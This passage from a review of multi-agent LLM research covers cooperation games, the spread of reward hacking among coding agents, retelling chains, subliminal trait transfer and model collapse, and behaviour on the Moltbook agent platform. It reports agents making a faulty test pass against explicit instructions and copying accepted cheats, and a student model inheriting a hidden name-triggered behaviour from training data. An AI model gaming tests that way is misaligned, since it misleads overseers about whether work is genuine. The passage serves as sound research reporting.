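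The results in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* look more hopeful. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had strategies from four newer models compete in pairs in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the population started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, cooperation was the most common final state for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, although its selfish strategies had taken over 65 per cent of the population in Willis and colleagues' public goods game with groups of 64.

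Zúñiga Bolívar does not explain why the two studies differ. One likely reason is that a pair plays 1,000 rounds, so each player can punish the other directly. In Willis and colleagues' groups, an agent learns only how many others cooperated, and if it stops giving, it hurts cooperators as well as free riders. Long-run cooperation among agents therefore seems to depend at least as much on the rules of the game as on the model.

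### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a less ambiguous kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking, which means getting a task scored as a success by cheating. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each session in each round as one agent. About 80 per cent of the sessions ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

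Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade working around the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the fault, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so every cheat that worked appeared as accepted and every correct solution as rejected.

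GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

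In later rounds, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This widely quoted figure covers GPT-5.6 Luna in live teams, and it overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. Some problems tempt agents more than others, so an agent that sees a cheat is also more likely to be working on a tempting problem. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats in the record:

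| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but it did not appear in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

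### Permission and method

An agent that sees a cheat in the record could infer that the team tolerates cheating, and it could also learn how to pass a test that honest code always fails.

Vaid separated the effect of permission from the effect of seeing the method by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected" or had no label. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that seeing the method matters too. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat with no author and no label, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60.

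Better checking did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came early. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. A similar note in the record, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

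Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, which had an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. The influence seems to have lasted mostly while the original text stayed in the context.

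### Simple and complex contagion

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the distinction researchers draw between simple and complex contagion. In simple contagion, a person or agent can adopt a behaviour after seeing it in one neighbour. In complex contagion, they adopt it only after seeing it in several.

Which networks are risky depends on how many cheating neighbours it takes to make an agent cheat. Suppose eight agents sit in a circle, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and agents 1 and 2 start to cheat. If one cheating neighbour is enough, agents 3, 4, 7 and 8 cheat in the next round and agents 5 and 6 in the round after. If it takes two, only agents 3 and 8 cheat in the next round, because each is linked to both 1 and 2. Agents 4 and 7 follow in the second round, and agents 5 and 6 in the third.

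If every odd-numbered agent is instead linked to all four even-numbered agents and to no odd-numbered ones, each agent still has four neighbours, but no two linked agents share a neighbour.

| Network | One cheating neighbour is enough | Two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Everyone cheats after 2 rounds | Everyone cheats after 3 rounds |
| Odd–even | Everyone cheats after 1 round | Nobody else ever cheats |

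Simple contagion travels faster when links reach across the network, while complex contagion needs clusters in which neighbours share neighbours.

Vaid's planted cheats look much more like simple contagion. If each accepted cheat had an independent chance of persuading a GPT-5.6 Terra agent to cheat, the cheating rates after none and one would imply a rate of about 89 per cent after three. The actual rate was 68 per cent, so further examples added less than the first, and there was no sign that agents needed to see several before cheating. In the choice between two letters, by contrast, agents responded to the balance of opinion in the whole group. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) reports that language model agents, compared with people, need a smaller share of others to adopt a new policy or technology before they do so themselves. This implies faster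 spread in networks with more of these agents.

Vaid tested how far cheating spreads in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating on the first of two problems rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they gave warnings. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

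The planted cheater did not cause all of the cheating. In the first round after it cheated, at most six agents in each network, about 3 per cent of the ordinary agents, could have seen it cheat, yet 11 per cent cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail is a likely reason. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that agents cheated 14 per cent of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, but never when the record was empty. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also had a planted cheater. If the 2 per cent figure includes these agents, the contrast with 44 per cent partly reflects the difference between the two problems.

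Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in networks with random links and 26 per cent in clustered ones. Simple contagion predicts a difference in this direction, but Vaid warns that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Cheating that models learn in training, without a researcher scripting it, can spread to other models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on coding tasks with flawed automatic checks until the models learned to cheat. They showed these models' code to 14 other models as examples. Given ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 almost never.

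This ranking nearly reverses the one in Vaid's experiments, where the OpenAI models copied cheats and the Claude model did not. The versions, tasks and cheats all differed, so neither ranking reliably shows how a company's models behave in general. GPT-5.5's good result also depended on the test. When its first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it cheated up to 29.5 per cent of the time, depending on whose code it had seen.

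Hu and colleagues also worked out when a small amount of cheating should grow. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the checks, and a small fraction x of such submissions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent copies a single cheat it sees, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when it sees none. In the next round, cheats make up roughly kxθ of all attempts and honest successes make up u, so the fraction of cheats is multiplied by

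R = kθ/u.

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.625 for an agent that solves 80 per cent of tasks. If the agent can solve 25 per cent, R is 2 and the fraction of cheating initially doubles each round. An agent can therefore spread cheating on hard tasks even if it is just as honest there as on easy tasks, where it reduces cheating's share.

This helps to explain why Vaid's results are so stark. No honest solution could pass, so the cheats had no accepted honest work to compete with. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, where honest success was possible, cheats usually became rarer along a chain of agents working on the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, some chains kept cheating after the original source had left. In one, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated increasingly often as their code accumulated more persuasive comments justifying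 it. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Why a model that is safe alone may not be safe in a group

The protective and harmful findings are consistent if agents treat whatever is in their context as evidence of what is normal and what works. Lai and colleagues' party agents had a long record of friendly talk before they met one selfish stranger. Vaid's agents had a rule against cheating, then saw a teammate break it successfully while honest work failed. Nobody has combined the two designs by giving coding agents a friendly history before they see an accepted cheat. The evidence for protection is much weaker than the evidence for harm, because it comes from a few agents running on two old models, and the first-step effect disappeared with the newer of the two. The best evidence that a group can restrain its members comes from Vaid's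 warnings, which stated the rule openly rather than relying on goodwill.

A safety test of a single agent measures how a model responds to contexts the testers thought of, but other agents supply different ones. GPT-5.6 Luna would look fairly honest in a test where it works alone, but with the same parameters and the same rule in its instructions, it cheated almost every time once the record contained an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that safety tests let agents see other agents' graded work.

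A failure that is rare in one agent is also more likely to occur somewhere in a large group. If an agent cheats once in a thousand tasks, testers may never notice. But if 256 such agents each do one task independently, the chance that at least one cheats is about 23 per cent. The effect on the group then depends on whether other agents copy the cheating, which single-agent tests do not measure.

Even a test of copying would miss some failures, because a group can fail without any agent changing its behaviour. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target by giving exactly their share. When Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents still gave their share, but nothing extra to cover the shortfall. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that aligning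 each agent separately does not guarantee that the population will be aligned.

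## How influence passes through retelling and training

A partner's text normally stops affecting an agent once it leaves the agent's context. Its influence lasts longer if the agent rewrites the text and passes it to another agent, which does the same, or if a developer trains a new model on it.

### The telephone game

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five such experiments with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in all.

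ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people do. It kept a larger share of negative details than positive ones (by about 12 percentage points), of social information than other information (32 points), and of details that fitted gender stereotypes than details that didn't (6 points). It also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively, such as whether a man who takes an old woman's bag is helping her or robbing her. Most of the change came in the first step, so these results are more about summarising than about chains.

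In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps, using six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, and starting from 20 human-written texts. Depending on the task, each agent had to rephrase the text it received without changing the meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

| Property | What happened along the chain |
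|---|---|
| Toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) | Quickly fell almost to zero |
| Positivity | Changed little with rephrasing, more with the looser tasks |
| Difficulty (years of schooling a reader needs) | Could survive one step intact and still change greatly over many |
| Length | Fell on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, rose with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B |

To look for attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value y from its starting value x:

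y = I + s·x.

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process brings the value closer to I/(1 − s), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. With I = 8 and s = 0.2, the position is 10 and the strength is 0.8, so a text with a difficulty of 20 should reach 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 after one chain and 10.4 after a second. Attractors were strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it.

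High attractor strength means only that the starting value no longer predicts the final one, and the final texts can still differ. In the Llama 3 chains, positivity split into two groups, and a fitted line can place the attractor between them, where few texts end up. Even so, results from the first step may not predict later ones. On the inspiration task, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

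### What survives a hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, in 100 chains of 100 agents each. Each agent had to share the important parts of a message with the next one. Every chain started from the same invented news article, which had 195 words and 26 tracked details. The final messages had about 50 words and kept 8.8 of the details on average.

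Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared quickly. Asking for a final version aimed at a human reader did not restore the missing details, because they were no longer in the context.

In another experiment, ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty. Agents made the tentative texts firmer and the confident ones milder, so certainty scores that had ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale all ended near 4.4. The agents were told to share the important parts, which may explain much of the detail lost from the news article. They weren't told to express moderate certainty, so the shift in certainty is better evidence of a tendency in the model.

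Random sampling also affects how long a chain keeps producing new sentences. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times. When the software always chose the most likely token, Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, chains produced new sentences for much longer. Some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns.

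### Iterated learning

The theory of iterated learning offers one explanation of where chains end. Each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers the rule behind them and produces examples for the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) sets out the main result. It assumes that all learners share a prior, which is the probability they give each rule before seeing any examples. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with its examples, then picks a rule at random according to the updated probabilities, called the posterior. In the long run, the probability that a learner picks a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability, however the chain began.

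Suppose there are two rules, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A learner that holds A produces example a with probability 0.9 and example b with probability 0.1. For a learner that holds B, these probabilities are reversed. The next learner's posterior for A is then

P(A | a) = (0.7 × 0.9)/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

P(A | b) = (0.7 × 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

If the previous learner held A, the next one also picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21 ≈ 0.88. If the previous learner held B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21 ≈ 0.28. The long-run share π of learners that hold A must therefore satisfy

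π = 0.88π + 0.28(1 − π),

which gives π = 0.28/0.40 = 0.70, the same as the prior.

| Generation | Chance of A if the chain starts with A | Chance of A if it starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 5 | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

This depends on learners picking at random. If each learner instead chose the more probable rule, it would choose A after a and B after b, and the chain would spend half its time on each. If the examples were also less informative, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, A would be more probable after either example and every learner would choose it. The same prior of 0.7 can therefore produce a long-run share for A of 50, 70 or 100 per cent.

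Language models don't always pick at random in this way. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in 100 more. Software then simulated ten flips of a coin that landed heads at the predicted rate, and GPT-4 was given those results in the next round. The chains drifted towards coins that always or never landed heads, which could mean that GPT-4 expects biased coins.

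Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, give another explanation. If a model just repeats the proportion it sees, turning seven heads in ten into 70 in 100, the proportion will drift by chance until it reaches all heads or all tails and stays there, whatever the model's prior. The starting number of heads should then affect where chains end. It did for GPT-4o mini but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B, and on a question about life expectancy the starting point did not affect any model's results. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so either explanation could be right for it.

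The theory also assumes a single prior, which a chain of different models does not have. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes another assumption, that each learner sees only its predecessor's output. But an agent with a search tool can often look up the original source.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training can pass on a trait that a reader would not find in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, leaving out the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names cats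 far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training, it named them in up to 50.4 per cent when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The figure reached 97.9 per cent when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The effect largely disappeared when the prompts didn't match. The student that scored 50.4 per cent named wolves in only 12.9 per cent of answers when the test had no system prompt.

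Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between models with the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They argue that making the teacher love cats also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting parameters can best imitate those numbers by changing its parameters in a similar direction, which makes the student love cats too.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a very small model. They also found some transfer between versions of Pythia with different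 starting parameters:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is in the probability that a student names the animal, and the controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The preference can therefore pass without a shared start, but a shared start made a very large difference in this experiment. The gap was smaller in OLMo, a second family of models, where the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when their starting parameters and training text both differed.

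In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more worrying traits between copies of the same Qwen model. One teacher cheated at chess, and students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the finished text.

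Another of their experiments is more relevant to agents that post online, because those agents reveal only their text. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling. Students trained on the text of these answers improved their letter-counting scores from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent.

Rewriting the data may weaken such transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that earlier researchers destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. This doesn't seem to work for every model. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia.

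### Models trained on model-written text

Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that indiscriminate training of this kind causes "irreversible defects". Their language model, OPT-125m (as reported in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, 2025), is tiny by current standards.

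Models trained on other models' text can lose rare words, partly because of sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a model that only counts words will never write it, and neither will later models trained only on that model's output. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found this loss in simple word-sequence models trained on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*, and found that fresh text replaces the lost words. Neural networks add further errors because they can't represent every pattern exactly and their training is imperfect.

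Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat collapse as a case of iterated learning. For ten generations, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. They started from the original model each time, so only the data could carry changes forward. Rare forms tended to disappear first. They also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

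Keeping only the passages that scored best on comprehension tests prevented the decline, while keeping the same number at random did not. The results probably overstate the effect of learning alone, because the researchers' sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens in every generation. That would remove rare forms even if the models learned perfectly.

In these experiments, new text replaced the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of numbers, then produces a new batch of the same size around its estimate. Each batch adds an independent random error with variance v. If each generation uses only the latest batch, the errors add up to a variance of tv after t generations. If it uses every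 batch so far, the newest is only 1/t of the data and moves the estimate by only 1/t of its error. The total variance is then

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds about 1.64v. After 100 generations the variance is 100v with replacement and 1.63v with accumulation. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, had reached a related conclusion about chains of learners, proving that a slight, steady increase in training from one generation to the next can keep a language from being lost.

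Research up to late 2026 supports the contrast between replacement and accumulation, though *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also describes results in which a model trained on accumulated data did worse than one trained on real data alone.

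Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition, and *Position* (2025), a critique of this literature, found eight in use. It isn't collapse if the word means error that grows without limit, but it could be if the word means doing significantly worse than with the same amount of natural data, as in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). A complete breakdown looks unlikely while developers keep older human text and add new text, even if some new human writing reflects the habits of models. Models could still gradually lose rare words and facts. The risk is greatest for a model trained mostly on recent posts by other agents, which comes closest to replacement.

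### Context and training compared

| | Through context | Through training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, from the next reply | Delayed until a developer trains and deploys a new model |
| Reach | Agents that receive the text or a retelling | Every agent that runs on the new model |
| Persistence | Until the text and its retellings leave all contexts and memories | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
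| Reversal | Remove the text and go back to the original source | Retrain an earlier version without the data |
| Detection | Compare messages in the log | Compare the model with a control trained on similar data |

Deleting a message doesn't delete the versions other agents have already passed on, so its influence can persist, as the influence of training does. But anyone with the log can compare those versions with the source and see which details were lost. Undoing the effects of training is harder, because the developer has to know which data to leave out. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that existing remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data or has reliable labels. A developer who collects text from the open web may not meet any of these conditions.

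Subliminal traits are the hardest to detect, because they can't be seen in the training data and tests of the model can miss them. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number lists did the same for 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. A tester who didn't think to vary the names could easily miss this behaviour.

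## What happens on platforms populated by agents

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher decides what each agent reads. On a public platform, thousands of agents with different owners, models and instructions read one another's posts, and people can intervene at any time. Platforms therefore give a better picture of how agents behave outside the laboratory, but make it harder to determine why. The two main studies of Moltbook, the largest such platform, seem to disagree about whether its agents influence one another.

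### How Moltbook works

Moltbook went online on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on other agents' posts and vote them up or down. The votes add up to a score for each agent, known as karma. People are only supposed to watch, but every agent has a human owner who sets it up and tells it to join.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. According to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), two text files shape what such an agent does. SOUL.md describes its personality. SKILL.md, which Moltbook supplies, explains how to use the site and suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its human with that day. At intervals of four hours or more, the software activates the agent, which reads part of the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. The agents also have memories. According to *Behavioral Determinants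 of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent can rewrite its own SOUL.md if its owner allows it, so something it reads could permanently change its personality.

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook in the first 72 hours, but registrations are a poor guide to the size of the community. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that a flaw in the database let anyone post as any agent. Moltbook went offline on 31 January to fix the flaw and reset every agent's login. By June the site claimed 2.9 million registered agents, but only about 207,000 with a verified owner. The verified figure is close to the 185,000 active agents that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted.

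Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder quotes a Meta executive who was interested in the site's registry, which ties verified agents to human owners. Moltbook was still running in late 2026.

### Interaction without much adaptation

Li, Li and Zhou asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes the agents. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in an AI-only society, rather than from the agent's own drift or outside events. Their data run from Moltbook's launch to 8 February 2026. After removing posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation, they had 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments.

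They first looked at the site as a whole by turning every post into an embedding vector and averaging each day's vectors into a daily centroid. After the first few days, the centroids were almost identical from one day to the next. Individual posts remained varied, with low average similarity to one another throughout.

Part of this settling is just arithmetic, because an average over few posts is noisy. Suppose that posts come from the same unchanging mix every day and that the average similarity between two posts is 0.1. Two days with n posts each then have a centroid similarity of roughly

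0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/n).

With 20 posts a day, the similarity between centroids is 0.69, and with 20,000 it is above 0.999. The number of agents in the daily interaction records rose from 19 on 28 January to 19,753 on 2 February, so the centroids would have become more alike even if nothing about the posts had changed. The low similarity between individual posts doesn't have this problem.

Vocabulary kept changing too. Li, Li and Zhou tracked phrases of one to five words and calculated, for each day, the share of active phrases that were new and the share that had last appeared the day before. Both rates settled well above zero, though the second is too high towards the end of the record because a phrase counts as gone even if agents used it again on 9 February, after the record ended. Posts also didn't keep gathering into tighter clusters, as the similarity between a post and its ten nearest neighbours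 rose for three days and then stayed level.

For every agent with at least ten posts, the researchers compared the first half of its posts with the second. Most agents changed little. Those that did change moved in different directions and did not get closer to the site's average.

They then tested whether agents respond to votes. They divided each agent's history into windows of ten posts and picked out the top and bottom 30 per cent by votes in each window. If agents learn from feedback, the next ten posts should move towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. On average the posts did neither, and the results looked the same with randomly shuffled votes.

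Li, Li and Zhou used a similar test for influence between partners. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared the agent's last 20 posts before the comment with its next 20. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on, and the result was much the same for a random post from the same day. They call this "interaction without influence". But the test could only detect influence that changed what an agent wrote about over its next 20 posts. It would miss an effect on the comment itself, and it could miss small effects if the agent commented on dozens of other posts in the meantime and each influenced it in a different direction.

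### Leaders and attention

Li, Li and Zhou also found no lasting leaders. For each day, they linked every commenter to the agents it replied to and ranked agents by PageRank, which gives a high score to agents that receive replies from other highly ranked agents. The top-ranked agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days. A handful of agents still stood out each day, but not always the same ones. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, and only one drew valid recommendations, which were inconsistent with each other.

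Attention on Moltbook is extremely unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which covers the first 12 days, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. The coefficient is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when a single account has everything. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. These totals don't show whether the same accounts stayed on top, but *Let There Be Claws* also found that accounts that joined early collected a disproportionate share of the votes, so some advantages apparently lasted.

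### Upvotes, personas and hostile replies

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60 per cent among agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35 per cent among those in the middle of the karma ranking.

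This is weaker evidence than it looks. If votes had no effect, and each of an agent's n posts were equally likely to be its most popular, the expected share would be

(n − 1)/2n,

which is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 49.5 per cent for one with 100. The decline from 60 to 35 per cent could therefore partly reflect less popular agents posting less. The figure of 60 per cent is above what chance would give, but it would also arise if posts from the site's first hectic days attracted the most votes.

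The second result is that most agents' posts became less similar to their personas, the descriptions they give of themselves, after their most upvoted post. This was true of 71 per cent of 9,214 agents, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Personas were a poor guide to behaviour in any case. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of random pairings of persona and text would pass, and only 5.8 per cent of posts and 11 per cent of comments passed it.

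Cryptocurrency minting may explain much of the change. In February, agents began posting short blocks of code to claim units of a token, and these messages make up 57.2 per cent of all the posts in the data, with 356,389 on 9 February alone. An agent that joined in would have posted far more than before, and its posts would have looked nothing like its persona, whether or not anybody had upvoted it. Feng and colleagues don't appear to have removed these messages from either analysis.

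The flood also produced the most interesting evidence of norms. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it in forums about other subjects, and 305 of these were complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents also complained in 30 forums where none of the messages had appeared. The models may have learned this attitude in training, since their training text contains many complaints about spam. The complaints are still better evidence of norms than the study's other measure, recurring types of post. On that measure, a language model judged that 130 of 189 forums had at least one cluster of posts showing a clear norm. But a type of post can recur simply because one owner's agents use a template.

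Hostile comments were more common after hostile posts and comments. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7 per cent of the comments below it were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent below other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9 per cent of later comments were too, compared with 11.1 per cent otherwise. Some subjects start arguments wherever they come up, so not all of this is contagion. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise warns that reply links show association, not causation. Most hostile comments got no reply, and agents' comments were less hostile than people's comments on Reddit.

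### Why the two studies disagree

| | Li, Li and Zhou | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Launch to 8 February | 27 January to 28 February |
| Posts | 290,251 | 1,044,201 |
| Mass-repeated posts | Removed | 57.2% are minting messages |
| Posts with at least one comment | 81% | 34% |
| Test of response to votes | Do the next ten posts resemble the popular ones among the last ten? | Does the agent post more, and less like its persona, after its most upvoted post? |
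| Test of response to other agents | An agent's next 20 posts | Comments in the same thread |

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Li, Li and Zhou's dataset ends the day before the large surge of minting messages, and they had deleted the most repetitive posts from it. The two studies' datasets differ so much that most posts have comments in one and most have none in the other.

The studies also tested different effects. An agent could post more after a success without changing what it writes about, or move away from its persona without moving towards what voters like. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes agents as shifting their content towards upvoted patterns, but Li, Li and Zhou tested for this effect and did not find it. MoltNet measured only the distance from the persona.

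The most important difference is probably how long an effect had to last. An agent that replies to a hostile post has that post in its context. After the agent writes several more posts, the hostile one has probably gone from its context, but the software still supplies the same personality file. An agent can therefore be easily provoked without changing in a lasting way. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of how agents leak private information, similarly argues that a community's norms can influence agents without being internalised, because seeing them in context is enough. On this reading, Moltbook offers some evidence of influence within a thread but very little of lasting influence.

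### How much people steer the agents

If an owner tells an agent what to post, the post is weak evidence of how agents influence one another. Ning Li tried to use timing to distinguish these posts from those that agents make on their own. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. For intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours it is 0.18, and for intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours it is 1.3.

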